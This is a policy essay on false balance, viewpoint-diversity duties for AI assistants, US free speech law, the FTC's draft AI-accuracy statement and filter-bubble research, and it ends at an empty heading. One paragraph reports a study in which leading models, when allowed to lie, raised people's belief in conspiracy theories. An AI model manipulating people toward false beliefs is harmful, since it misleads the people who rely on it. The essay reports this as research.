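Terzian (2025), in *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance*, explains how false balance misleads even sensible readers. Most people can't assess the evidence on a technical question, so they rely on what experts think. She imagines finding an unsigned painting among her late grandmother's belongings and taking it to the only two painting experts in an art history department. One says it is by a famous artist and the other says it isn't, so she reasonably reserves judgement. But suppose 97 of 100 experts thought it was an amateur's work, and a newspaper quoted one expert from each side. Its readers would also reserve judgement, but without good reason, even though every quotation was accurate.

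The BBC's experience suggests that a rule about balance can lead to fringe views getting too much attention. In 2011 the BBC Trust, then the broadcaster's governing body, criticised its "undue attention to marginal opinion" on climate change and blamed an "over-rigid" use of its impartiality guidelines, according to *A dangerous balancing act*. The guidelines that Terzian quotes ask for "due weight", which needn't mean equal weight. Yet in 2018 a local BBC station invited a Green campaigner and a climate change denier to debate whether climate change is real. Equal time is easy to defend when someone complains, so an AI company with a regulator to satisfy might well choose it too.

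Terzian also cites the Conservatives' claim, during the 2019 British election campaign, that they were building 40 new hospitals. Public documents contradicted the claim. The BBC's fact-checkers said so online, but the BBC's main television bulletin reported only the prime minister's claim and the Labour leader's denial.

### What newspapers did with climate science

*Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004), the classic study, examined a random sample of 636 news stories about global warming from four leading US newspapers, published between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 that covered the human role in warming, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute and the view that natural changes explain all of it. Another 35% mentioned both views but stressed the human contribution, which was closest to what scientists thought. Most stories in 1988 and 1989 matched the science.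 From 1990, stories that gave both views equal attention became the most common, as the issue became more political and a small group of sceptics became regular sources for reporters.

These figures measure newspaper coverage, not readers' beliefs. Inkstain's 2005 blog post *The Media and Climate Change* objected that surveys had repeatedly shown the US public accepting that greenhouse gases alter the climate. However, *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* reports that the public put the scientific consensus at only about 57–67%, when it was around 97%. Both can be true, since people may accept a finding and still underestimate how many scientists share it. One would expect false balance to cause this underestimate, though lobbyists who posed as experts probably contributed too.

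Newspapers have since improved a lot. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) examined 17 newspapers in five English-speaking countries from 2005 to 2019. Of 2,662 articles that discussed the causes of climate change, 90% were accurate, about 6% gave false balance, and about 4% denied or played down the human role. Accuracy rose from 87% to 92% over the period, according to Grist. The two studies aren't strictly comparable, because the later one covers more countries and includes letters and opinion pieces. Such pieces seem more likely than news stories to contain denial, so news reporting may have improved even more than the figures suggest. Newspapers improved without any law about viewpoints, which gives some support to critics of a viewpoint requirement.

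AI models may not be prone to false balance. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, asked three small open models about climate change, vaccines and evolution, sometimes adding remarks from a sceptical user. None of the models resorted to false balance on climate change when the user was sceptical, and one, Llama, asserted the consensus more firmly. However, Llama rebutted vaccine myths slightly less firmly when the user was sceptical, and its statements of climate facts weakened over five turns of growing scepticism. Still, a badly drafted rule could introduce false balance into models that mostly avoid it.

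Readers may not end up believing the truth when an assistant sets out both sides. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that several leading models, when prompts allowed lying, could substantially raise people's belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Later corrections reversed the damage. The models' arguments were one-sided, so a two-sided summary would probably do less harm, but an assistant can evidently write a persuasive case for something false.

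### Four kinds of question

Much of the dispute goes away if an assistant first works out whether a question is about facts or values. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) describes an alternative to false balance that weights each position according to the evidence for it. This works for facts but gives no guidance about values.

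"Are humans causing global warming?" is a question of settled fact. A good summary would read, "Yes. Human activity is the main cause of the warming since 1950, and virtually all the scientists who study this agree." It doesn't need a paragraph from the other side. If a reader asks why some people doubt it, the assistant should explain their arguments and why they are wrong.

"How much would the rent cap reduce building?" is a question of **disputed fact**. If three studies of caps in other cities had produced different estimates, the summary could read: "The cap would probably reduce building by a few per cent. Two studies of similar caps found falls of 2% and 5%. A third found 15%, but that cap covered new buildings and this one wouldn't." The reader gets all the evidence and the reason to give one study less weight.

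No study could settle a question of **disputed values**, such as "Does someone who has rented a flat for twenty years have a right to stay?" Here the assistant should give no verdict and should state each position in terms its supporters would accept: "Some people think that twenty years in a home give a person a claim to it that money shouldn't override. Others think the owner agreed to let the flat for a limited time and owes nothing afterwards. A third view is that tenants who have to move deserve help from the city rather than the landlord." How much space each position gets depends on the target distribution, the mix of viewpoints used as the standard for judging the answer.

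"Should I vote for the cap?" mixes facts and values, as most political questions do. The assistant should state the facts once and then show how the answer depends on values: "The cap would probably help current tenants to stay and would slow building by a few per cent. That favours the cap if you care most about people who live here now, but counts against it if you care most about people still looking for a home." A summary that only reported what landlords and tenants say would make the effect on building look like a landlord's opinion.

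### A newspaper that added the other side to everything

On 3 March 2025 the Los Angeles Times launched Insights, an AI feature that rates the politics of an opinion piece, summarises it and adds opposing views. Its owner, Patrick Soon-Shiong, had complained that one-sided opinion pages become an "echo chamber", according to the Associated Press report *Don't like a columnist's opinion?* (Click2Houston, 2025). TheWrap's *LA Times Pulls AI Tool One Day After Launch for Downplaying KKK* reported that editors did not review the AI's text before publication.

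Insights caused trouble within a day. The columnist Gustavo Arellano had written that Anaheim, California, should remember the Ku Klux Klan's role in its past. Under "different views on the topic", Insights added that some local accounts present the 1920s Klan as a response to social change "rather than an explicitly hate-driven movement". The newspaper removed the notes after an outcry. Reilly reported for CNN in *The LA Times' new AI tool sympathized with the KKK* that hours after the notes were removed, Soon-Shiong had seen neither the column nor the AI's response.

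The sentence was arguably true. Arellano himself said that the AI "actually got that right", because people in the area have played down the Klan for a century, and some of the newspaper's staff thought the backlash was overblown. The note ended with the point that such accounts minimise the Klan's threat. A historian could have put the same sentence in an article about how the city excused the Klan. The harm came from placing it under a heading that made it look like a rival opinion about whether the Klan was hateful.

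Insights also labelled a right-leaning article about the Los Angeles wildfires as centrist, and the counterpoint it offered left out Donald Trump's threat to withhold federal aid from the city. Nieman Lab, which covers journalism, reviewed the tool and found weak sources and citations that did not contain the points they were cited for.

But on ordinary political columns the feature sometimes did well. Matt Lewis, a self-described Reagan Republican, had attacked the Trump administration's deportations. Insights labelled him "center-left", which amused him, and added the argument that tighter immigration rules protect American workers. He called the counterpoints "very fair". By April 2025 the newspaper had dropped a separate "bias meter" but kept Insights, according to TheWrap's *The LA Times Has 'Moved On' From AI-Driven Bias Meter*. Editors checking each note would probably have caught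 the Klan note. But editors can't check every answer from an assistant that handles millions of questions a day, so the assistant has to sort the questions itself.

### People sort questions differently

Boykoff and Boykoff's paper shows how hard it is to separate questions of fact from questions of value. They also found that 78% of 367 stories about what to do about global warming gave balanced attention to options from cautious to urgent and from voluntary to compulsory. They counted this as bias too, arguing that scientists agreed on the need for immediate, mandatory action. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) accepted that false balance was a real problem but objected that Boykoff and Boykoff had confused what the science says with what people ought to do. The objection seems right, because how fast the planet will warm is a question for scientists, but how much people should pay now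 to protect later generations is partly a question of values, on which scientists have no special authority.

Values can also look settled. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) tested several models and decided that questions based on the UN Declaration of Human Rights deserved a direct answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered directly 65% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet offered several viewpoints 69% of the time. Whether Claude was wrong to do so depends on whether human rights are open to debate, and many governments act as if they are.

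AI models given the same definition of neutrality can disagree about whether a text is neutral and still agree on which of two texts is more neutral. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) gave four models a detailed definition and asked them to rate articles about 1,394 politicians in Wikipedia and in Grokipedia, which the model Grok wrote. DeepSeek rated 87% of the articles neutral, and Claude only 25%. When the researchers repeated part of the test without the definition, 86% of the ratings stayed exactly the same, so the models seem to have relied mainly on their own standards. All four still rated Wikipedia more neutral than Grokipedia.

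### Approximating neutrality

Fisher and colleagues argue that no AI system can be politically neutral. The middle of the political spectrum is itself a position, and staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which some people reject. Neutrality is also technically difficult because models learn from biased text and human ratings, and their answers vary by chance. But neutrality can be a matter of degree, so they propose eight ways of approximating it. Four apply to single answers, three to an assistant's overall behaviour, and one to the full range of assistants.

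| Technique | What it could mean for "Should the city cap rents?" | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The assistant declines to answer | The user learns nothing |
| Avoidance | It explains what a rent cap is | The facts it picks may still favour a side |
| Reasonable pluralism | It gives every reasonable position | Long answers, and someone must define "reasonable" |
| Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the answer as biased | Labelled bias can still sway people |
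| Uniform neutrality | It answers landlords and tenants alike | It ignores their different needs |
| Reflective neutrality | It leans the way the user leans | It reinforces the user's bias |
| System transparency | Its maker publishes its known biases | Users who know of a bias may still absorb it |
| Neutrality through diversity | Competing assistants lean different ways | Most models in 2025 leaned liberal |

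These techniques conflict. An assistant can't both give everyone the same answer and mirror each user's politics, so a law that simply demanded neutrality would be as vague as one that simply demanded diversity. Fisher and colleagues suggest a decision tree that picks a technique for each question, but they admit that "Is climate change caused by human activity?" is a difficult case, because people would answer the tree's own questions differently. That is a weakness in the tree, since the climate question has a well-supported answer that an assistant can give even though neutrality is impossible.

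### Limiting diversity to reasonable views

Supporters of a duty can accept most of this and limit the duty to reasonable or well-evidenced views. They would ask for several positions on the rent cap but only one on the shape of the Earth. This is the "reasonable pluralism" in the table. Fisher and colleagues take the phrase from the political philosopher John Rawls, who deliberately left "reasonable" vague.

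*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to make the limit more exact. Let *H* be the set of viewpoints that people support or regard as defensible, and *M* the set that appears in a model's answer. Then:

- coverage = (number of viewpoints in both *M* and *H*) ÷ (number in *H*)
- validity = (number of viewpoints in both *M* and *H*) ÷ (number in *M*)

If there are four defensible positions on rent control, and an answer gives three of them plus two baseless ones, its coverage is 75% (three of the four defensible positions) and its validity is 60% (three of the five positions it gives). A rule based only on coverage would reward an assistant for listing every view it could find. Measuring validity as well would penalise it for including baseless views.

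Bland answers wouldn't satisfy such a rule either. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites research in which covering more legitimate viewpoints was associated with somewhat lower scores for political neutrality. Lawmakers would therefore have to decide whether they wanted broader coverage or greater neutrality.

### Who would draw the line

The formulas don't determine which views belong in *H*. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* points out that the result depends on who proposed the viewpoints, who judged them defensible, and how the judges handled disagreements.

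Governments are a poor choice to decide which views AI summaries include, because they are often parties to the dispute. In September 2025 the US president warned against taking paracetamol in pregnancy, citing a link with autism. The medical review *Paracetamol in pregnancy* criticises journalists for presenting his warnings and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid. A regulator who answered to the president might have required AI summaries to do the same. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which lobbied against climate policy, used *Journalistic Balancing Act?* to accuse Boykoff and Boykoff of making a case for censorship. Their paper proposes no ban, but the charge would be fair against officials who told AI assistants which opinions to leave out.

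Scientific bodies are much better judges of facts. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, publishes assessments that an assistant can follow and a critic can check. Most local questions have no such body, however, and experts shouldn't decide which moral views count. A broad sample of the public could do that better, though it would be a bad guide to the science.

AI companies will do most of the sorting in any case, since an assistant has to classify each question before it answers. The law could leave those decisions to the companies but require them to publish and explain their classifications, so that climate scientists, landlords and tenants' unions could see how a company had classified the questions that concern them and object.

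## The free speech objection and US law

In the United States, even a law that only required AI companies to publish how they classify contested questions would face a challenge in court. The principle behind the challenge is that no government should decide which mix of views is balanced. If the city council that proposed the rent cap could also fine an assistant for an unbalanced answer about it, the resident would have good reason to distrust every answer she got before the vote. Choosing better officials wouldn't help much, because the power passes to whoever wins the next election.

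People who hold this view may want variety as much as Sunstein does, but they object to the state measuring it. The US record is a good test of the objection because the federal government required broadcasters to present contrasting views for almost forty years and then stopped.

### The fairness doctrine

From 1949 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses US radio and television stations, required them to give reasonable time to controversial issues of public importance and to give contrasting views on those issues a reasonable opportunity to be heard. The second requirement made internal pluralism a legal duty, and it applied to a station's programmes as a whole. A station could broadcast a speech against a rent cap on Monday and a tenant's reply on Thursday, and the two didn't have to be the same length.

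The Supreme Court upheld the fairness doctrine in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969). In 1964 a small Pennsylvania station had broadcast a preacher's attack on Fred Cook, who had written a hostile book about Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate. Cook asked for free time to reply, the station refused, and the FCC sided with Cook. The Court based its reasoning on the scarcity of frequencies. Far more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies, and two stations on the same frequency would interfere with each other, so the government had to license a few and exclude everyone else. In return, it could require those few to share the airwaves with other views. The justices put the rights of viewers and listeners above those of broadcasters.

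That reasoning doesn't apply well to AI. Launching an assistant doesn't require one of a limited number of government licences, and assistants don't interfere with each other as radio signals can. In 1997, the Court also declined to extend the scarcity argument to the internet. Search indexes and computing power are scarce in the sense that they are expensive, but printing presses were expensive too.

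By the 1980s the FCC had turned against the doctrine. Congress passed a bill in 1987 to write it into law, but President Reagan vetoed the bill, and the FCC abandoned the doctrine that August. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026), a submission from a technology policy think tank, quotes Reagan's argument that the First Amendment exists to promote "a diversity of viewpoints in the public forum as a whole" rather than in any one outlet. TechFreedom now applies this argument for external pluralism to AI.

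### Whether the doctrine chilled speech or widened it

The doctrine's opponents said it reduced debate on the air. A station that broadcast an hour-long programme on rent control, for example, might face demands from landlords for time to reply, and might have to pay lawyers to answer a complaint while its licence was up for renewal. It could avoid both risks by playing records instead. The doctrine's first duty, to cover controversial issues, should have prevented this, but the FCC hardly ever enforced it. In 1985 the commission concluded that the doctrine did discourage controversial programmes, based partly on broadcasters' own accounts of what they had avoided. Those accounts are weak evidence, since the broadcasters wanted the doctrine abolished.

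In a 1997 paper, the economists Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa tracked the programming formats of US radio stations between 1975 and 1995. They found that news, talk and public affairs formats grew several-fold on AM radio after the repeal, and took this as a sign that the doctrine had been suppressing such programmes.

Critics have two good replies. First, other things changed at about the same time. Music listeners had been moving to FM, so AM stations needed something else to broadcast, and satellites made it cheap to send one talk show to hundreds of stations. Rush Limbaugh's conservative show went national in 1988. Radio formats alone can't show how much of the growth came from the repeal. Second, more talk doesn't necessarily mean more viewpoints. In 2007 the Center for American Progress and Free Press, two left-leaning groups, reported that 91% of weekday political talk on the news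 and talk stations of the five largest commercial owners was conservative. But the groups blamed this mostly on concentrated ownership, and doubted that the fairness doctrine alone had ever been an effective remedy.

In at least one case the fairness doctrine clearly put new speech on the air. In 1967 the FCC ruled that stations carrying cigarette advertisements had to give significant time to the case against smoking. Stations had little commercial reason to do this, and for about three years viewers regularly saw anti-smoking messages that they would otherwise have seen much less often. But the dangers of smoking were a matter of evidence, so this example supports requiring accuracy more than it supports requiring balance.

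The journalist Fred Friendly reported in the 1970s that Democrats had organised complaints under the fairness doctrine against right-wing radio programmes in the 1960s, hoping to make them too expensive to carry. Cook's complaint grew out of that effort. This supports the free speech objection more strongly than the radio figures do, because it shows officials' allies using a balance rule against the officials' critics.

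An AI company could escape a balance rule as radio stations did, by avoiding contested topics. If the law covered only the answers an assistant gives, the company could, for example, have it decline any questions about rent control.

### Newspapers and feeds

The fairness doctrine never applied to newspapers, and in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Florida law that imposed a similar duty on them. The law required a newspaper that attacked a candidate's record to print the candidate's reply, free and just as prominently. Pat Tornillo, a union leader running for the state legislature, demanded space after the Herald criticised him. The Court reasoned that replies would take up space editors wanted for other material, and that editors might avoid controversy so they wouldn't have to print replies. Even if replies had cost the paper nothing, the law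 would still have let the state interfere with editors' decisions about what to print. Tornillo argued that a few owners controlled the press and shut other people out. The Court took that complaint seriously and still ruled against him, so evidence that a few companies dominate AI answers may not save a balance rule either.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court considered the argument as it applied to social media. Florida and Texas had restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts, largely because legislators thought the platforms were biased against conservatives. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't examined everything the laws covered. Five justices also said that a platform exercises editorial judgement when it compiles a feed according to its own content standards, and that it is "no job for government to decide what counts as the right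 balance". Three others called that discussion non-binding.

The five justices did not rule on feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, without applying the platform's own content standards. The resident's feed of landlord posts, assembled from her clicks, might be such a feed. Oddly, a company that makes careful editorial choices could then get more protection from a diversity rule than one that makes none.

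### Text that a model writes

An assistant does some of what *Moody* describes when it picks articles, ranks them and links to them. In an earlier case, *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), pro-democracy writers sued a Chinese search engine for leaving their work out of its results. A federal court in New York ruled against them because it considered the selection of results protected editorial judgement. A resident who sued an assistant for omitting the tenants' union could expect to lose for the same reason.

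In *Tornillo*, the newspaper would have printed the reply under someone else's name. A law that made an assistant write the tenants' case itself would put the argument in the assistant's own voice, which looks like a greater intrusion if that voice is legally the company's. The point about space in *Tornillo* also applies, since a 150-word summary has to drop something to make room.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three digital rights groups that filed a joint comment with the US government, argue that an AI model's output is the company's speech. Before a model can answer questions usefully, its developers have to choose what to train it on, which of its answers to reward, and what instructions to give it. The groups argue that these choices are as expressive as an editor's, and that there is no neutral, unaltered model underneath them.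 They add that users have a separate right to receive information, whoever or whatever produced it.

But nobody at the company chose the sentences in the resident's answer, or knew what they would be. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority in *Moody*, wondered in a separate opinion whether handing decisions to AI might weaken the link to a human speaker. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death, said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. She did let the company rely on its users' rights. That was an early ruling by one trial judge, and the Supreme Court has not settled the question. Users' rights could also support a requirement to show diverse viewpoints, since the Supreme Court relied on listeners' rights in *Red Lion* to justify a duty to present more views.

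The law is also unsettled on how much disclosure the government can require. Courts are fairly lenient about rules that make a business state "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its product, and much stricter about rules that make it express an opinion. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and its co-signers think a carefully drafted law could require a standard fact sheet about each model, or publication of the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a company gives its model before the user types anything. The prompt already exists, so publishing it doesn't make the company take a new position. The signers are more doubtful about requiring scores on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, because reviews have found persistent flaws in how well existing benchmarks measure what they are meant to.

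A list of the outlets that an assistant cites and pays would probably be on the safe side of this line. A report on which positions the assistant wrongly leaves out might not be, because the company would have to say which positions deserve inclusion. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The more ambitious duties are even harder to defend. If AI answers count as the company's speech, *Moody* leaves little room for a compulsory diverse default, and even less for a guarantee in every answer. The outcome for an optional button is harder to predict, because the user would be asking for the other positions. The EU has no First Amendment and already places wider duties on very large services.

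### Federal action against "ideological" AI

The Trump administration has taken a different approach to balance, by objecting to AI that it considers slanted. Executive Order 14319, of July 2025, bars federal agencies from buying models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). The order names some of the ideas the administration objects to, including critical race theory and systemic racism, but lets sellers meet part of its requirements by disclosing a system prompt. In June 2026 the government proposed a contract clause requiring a model to be a "neutral, nonpartisan tool".

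The government has much more freedom as a buyer than as a regulator. Even the Electronic Frontier Foundation and its co-signers accept that the order may be lawful where it covers the government's own purchases. The order could still affect everyone else if companies find it easier to sell the public the same model than to maintain two.

Executive Order 14365, issued in December 2025, went further. It directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to explain how that law applies when states require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The order's main target was a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. On 1 July 2026 the FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to publish a draft policy statement and ask for comments.

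The commission's reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. AI companies tell customers, openly or by implication, that their systems aim to give the best and most accurate answer they can.
2. Customers reasonably believe this.
3. A company that secretly steers its system towards some other goal, such as an ideological one, may therefore be deceiving them, which Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids.
4. Obeying a state law is no excuse, and federal law may override a state law that requires such deception.

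If an assistant invents a figure about rents because of the limits of the technology, the commission does not consider the error itself deceptive, though a company could still face action for misstating how often errors happen. The commission is concerned with deliberate steering. The draft's examples include a company that trains a model to correct what the company believes are "historical injustices" in the facts, or that puts "so-called 'equity'" ahead of accuracy.

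A company can avoid liability by disclosing its aims. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), a summary by lawyers at Covington, notes that the disclosure must be prominent enough to change what customers expect. A line in the terms of service is not enough, and neither is a single notice that later advertising contradicts.

The theory could easily apply to news feeds as well as assistants. Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026), in a public comment for the libertarian Cato Institute, point out that the FTC used a very similar argument in February 2026, when it warned Apple News that its choice of stories might deceive users.

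### The objections to the FTC's theory

Most critics object on free speech grounds, and they come from both left and right. Szóka and colleagues argue that the FTC can't police a claim to be accurate without deciding what is accurate. The commission used to agree. In 2004 its chairman turned down a petition to investigate Fox News over the slogan "Fair and Balanced" because he could not judge the slogan without judging the news. Encyclopedia publishers made bigger promises than AI companies do, including freedom from bias of any kind, but the FTC pursued them over their sales practices rather than those promises.

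They also criticize the evidence about what customers expect. The draft relies on a Forbes article about an Anthropic report, which found that 8.7% of users checked important facts in their conversations with Claude. The FTC concludes from this that the other 90% or so trust the system to serve their objectives. As Szóka and colleagues say, those users may just be busy or lazy. A survey could measure directly whether people expect AI to be neutral, but the draft cites none.

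The Electronic Frontier Foundation and its co-signers say the draft discriminates between viewpoints because its examples of distortion come from one side of politics. They compare it to a federal agency deciding which newspapers had put ideology before truth and making those papers carry a warning. A later commission could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science or vaccines. They also note that xAI advertises Grok as "truth-seeking" and "unfiltered", while Anthropic advertises Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", so customers have some reason to expect different answers from the two models.

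Inserra and colleagues at Cato agree with the FTC that laws like Colorado's interfere with speech, but say that replacing many regulators with one doesn't solve the problem. They argue that Americans disagree about what a fair answer on immigration or guns would be, so any answer will fall short of what some large group expects, and the FTC would have to choose whose expectations count. They would rather the FTC taught people to judge AI answers for themselves.

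The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, defends the state laws with a different argument. Its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) barely discuss the First Amendment. They argue that customers expect companies to obey the law and not to discriminate, so a company that does both deceives nobody. This is persuasive for a tool that screens job applicants, but less so for news, because knowing that an assistant obeys the law tells the resident very little about how the law has changed her answer. EPIC makes a stronger argument that only Congress can decide to override state AI laws, and that it has so far refused.

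The free speech critics are right about most of what the draft covers, but Szóka and colleagues go too far when they rule out any action over claims of objectivity, as one of their own examples shows. The FTC sued the publisher of a book about diabetes, and the court declined to judge the book's medical advice but found two false claims in the advertising. One was that the method had nothing to do with changing one's diet, though anyone could see from reading the book that part of it did.

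A hidden instruction can be just as easy to check. If a company advertised that it never told its model what to say about politics, and its system prompt told the model to oppose rent caps, the FTC could compare the two texts without taking a side on rent caps. A policy limited to cases like that would be much easier to defend. The draft goes well beyond such cases, because it relies on promises that companies supposedly implied and on words it doesn't define, such as "ideological".

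The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still seems to be only a proposal. The Federal Register, the US government's official journal, published it as a proposed statement on 7 July, and there was no sign of a final version by late September. Even if adopted, it would not be binding law. The commission would still have to bring a case against a company and persuade a court that its reading of Section 5 was right.

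### Disclosed and hidden diversity policies

Suppose a company voluntarily has its assistant present the main positions on contested questions, with a short notice beside such answers saying, "People disagree about this, so here are the main views." The notice should satisfy the FTC's draft, because the commission accepts that truthful statements about a model's aims can prevent deception, and this one is clear, accurate and in the right place. But Arnold & Porter caution that the draft leaves much open about what companies must disclose and how often, so the company couldn't be certain that the notice was enough.

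If the company kept the policy secret, the result would depend on what the policy did:

- **An open question.** The resident asks "Does rent control work?" and gets three positions. She may well have expected that, so there is probably no deception even without a notice.
- **A request for one side.** She asks for a letter against the cap, and a hidden rule makes the assistant soften her arguments for the sake of balance. The assistant has put another goal ahead of hers without telling her, which fits the FTC's theory closely.
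- **A boost for a neglected group.** A feed secretly moves lodgers' posts to the top, as Helberger's critical model recommends. This is the likeliest target, since the draft names "equity" as a goal that companies might hide.
- **A settled fact.** A hidden rule adds a sceptic to every answer on vaccines. This is false balance, and it costs readers the accuracy that the FTC says they were promised.

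So a hidden diversity policy could breach the statement, but wouldn't always. In a footnote, the commission admits that the line may be hard to draw, but counts "a singular ideological objective over all else" as crossing it. A policy of showing several positions is nearly the opposite. Much would depend on whether the officials in charge regarded diversity itself as an ideology.

A state could also require assistants to present diverse viewpoints and to tell users that they do so. The FTC would struggle to show that such a law forces companies to deceive anyone. Sayyed (2026), in another comment on the draft, argues more generally that the commission undermined its case for overriding state laws when it conceded that disclosure can prevent deception. *Moody* is a much bigger obstacle for the state. A company that adopts the same policy voluntarily doesn't face that obstacle, because the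 First Amendment protects its right to choose or refuse a diverse default.

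## Whether algorithms narrow what people see

A diverse default matters much more if people would otherwise see only one side. The best-known argument that they do is in *The Filter Bubble* (2011), by the American activist Eli Pariser, who coined the term. He argued that personalised search engines and feeds surround each user with material the software expects them to like. During the Gulf of Mexico oil spill in 2010, he asked two friends to search Google for "BP". One got information for investors, and the other got news. If searches about rent control worked this way, a landlord and her tenant could type the same words and each conclude that the evidence was on their side.

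Comparing two friends' results for one search doesn't prove much. Messy Matters' *Popping the Filter Bubble*, a blog post by a researcher who tested the filter bubble theory, describes it as persuasive and supported by laboratory studies, but notes that popular news sites don't seem to carry much extreme political content.

Pariser's theory also combines three things that can happen separately. Personalisation can narrow what people see. People can narrow it themselves through *selective exposure*, the tendency to choose material they agree with. Ranking can change people's opinions, even in a feed that shows both sides.

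### How much software removes and how much people skip

*Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (2015), by Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, studied six months of data on 10.1 million US users who stated their politics on their profiles. As Facebook researchers, they could see every story that a user's friends shared, which of those appeared on the user's screen, and which the user clicked. They classified each news story as liberal, conservative or neutral by the politics of the people who shared it.

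If users had received their news from random strangers, about 45% of the stories liberals received and about 40% of those conservatives received would have come from the other side. Among the stories their friends actually shared, the figures were 24% and 35%. So liberals lost nearly half of the opposing stories because of who their friends were, before any software was involved.

Facebook's ranking then removed a few more opposing stories. They were 8% less likely than agreeing stories to appear in a liberal's feed and 5% less likely to appear in a conservative's. If the feed showed a liberal 50 of every 100 agreeing stories her friends shared, it would show her about 46 of every 100 opposing ones. Among the stories they saw, liberals were 6% less likely to click on an opposing story than on an agreeing one, and conservatives were 17% less likely.

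Bakshy and colleagues concluded that people's choices limit their exposure to opposing views more than algorithms do. Their figures support this for conservatives, but for liberals, Facebook's ranking reduced exposure slightly more than their own clicking did. The two effects are also hard to separate because the ranking depended partly on which websites a user had clicked on before. Facebook employed the researchers, and their sample was unusual because it included only people who state their politics on their profiles. In a follow-up post, *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015), the researchers wrote that such people use Facebook more than others do and are probably more interested in politics.

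Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016), in *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption*, looked beyond Facebook. They used three months of browsing records from 2013 for 50,000 Americans who regularly read news online. They scored each outlet by the estimated share of its readers who had voted Republican, which gave ABC News 0.48 and Fox News 0.59, and scored each reader by the outlets she typically read. If μᵢ and μⱼ are the scores of two readers picked at random, then:

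segregation = √(average of (μᵢ − μⱼ)²)

Overall segregation was 0.11, the distance between ABC News and Fox News. For opinion pieces, it was 0.13 when people went straight to a news site, 0.17 when they came through social media, and 0.20 through a search engine.

That looks like Pariser's bubble, but social media and search were also associated with more reading from the side a person liked less. Both can be true because people who go straight to news sites visit very few of them. In this sample, 78% of readers got most of their news from a single publication. Suppose the resident reads only one mildly conservative newspaper, then joins a social network that leads her to eight articles by landlords and two by tenants. Her average moves further from her neighbours', but she also reads two more articles from the other side. Kitchens, Johnson and Gray, who analysed four years of browsing by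 nearly 200,000 US adults, likewise treat the variety of people's sources and the slant of those sources as separate outcomes.

Flaxman and colleagues found the overall effect modest, mainly because people did almost four-fifths of their news reading by going straight to news sites. That was in 2013, and social media now matter far more. But going straight to news sites didn't give people much variety either. Readers with a clear political leaning got less than 5% of their partisan articles from the other side.

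These browsing records couldn't show whether search engines gave people different results or people chose differently from the same results. Robertson, Green and colleagues could distinguish the two in *Users choose to engage with more partisan news* (2023) because volunteers installed a browser extension that saved the results pages Google showed them. According to Northeastern University, the study covered 275 people in 2018 and 418 in 2020, and about 328,000 searches in total.

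An earlier draft, *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022), gives the size of the gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats at each stage. It scores news sites from −1 (only Democrats share them) to 1 (only Republicans do).

| | Gap in 2018 | Gap in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News sites in the results Google showed | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News sites people opened from those results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
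| All news sites people visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

In 2020, the gap in what Google showed people was roughly the distance between the Washington Post and the New York Times, while the gap in what they visited was about the distance between Fox News and the much more right-wing Breitbart. Even the small gap in results came partly from differences in age and in what people typed. For political news on Google, this is fairly strong evidence against a filter bubble and for selective exposure.

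Facebook looked more divided in 2020. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes an analysis of the political news seen by 208 million US adults. The news sites that conservatives saw had audiences about 35 percentage points more conservative than those of the sites that liberals saw. This gap widened from what people could have seen to what they saw, and again to what they clicked, liked or shared. It was greater for posts from Pages and Groups, which people choose to follow or join, than for posts from friends. The analysis attributes the widening to both algorithms and users.

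But links to political news made up only about 4% of what people saw on Facebook. Across posts of every kind, 20.6% of users got more than three-quarters of what they saw from like-minded friends, Pages and Groups. The researchers call such extreme cases infrequent. That is fair to say of the typical user, but a fifth of Facebook's US users is tens of millions of people.

### Switching the algorithm off

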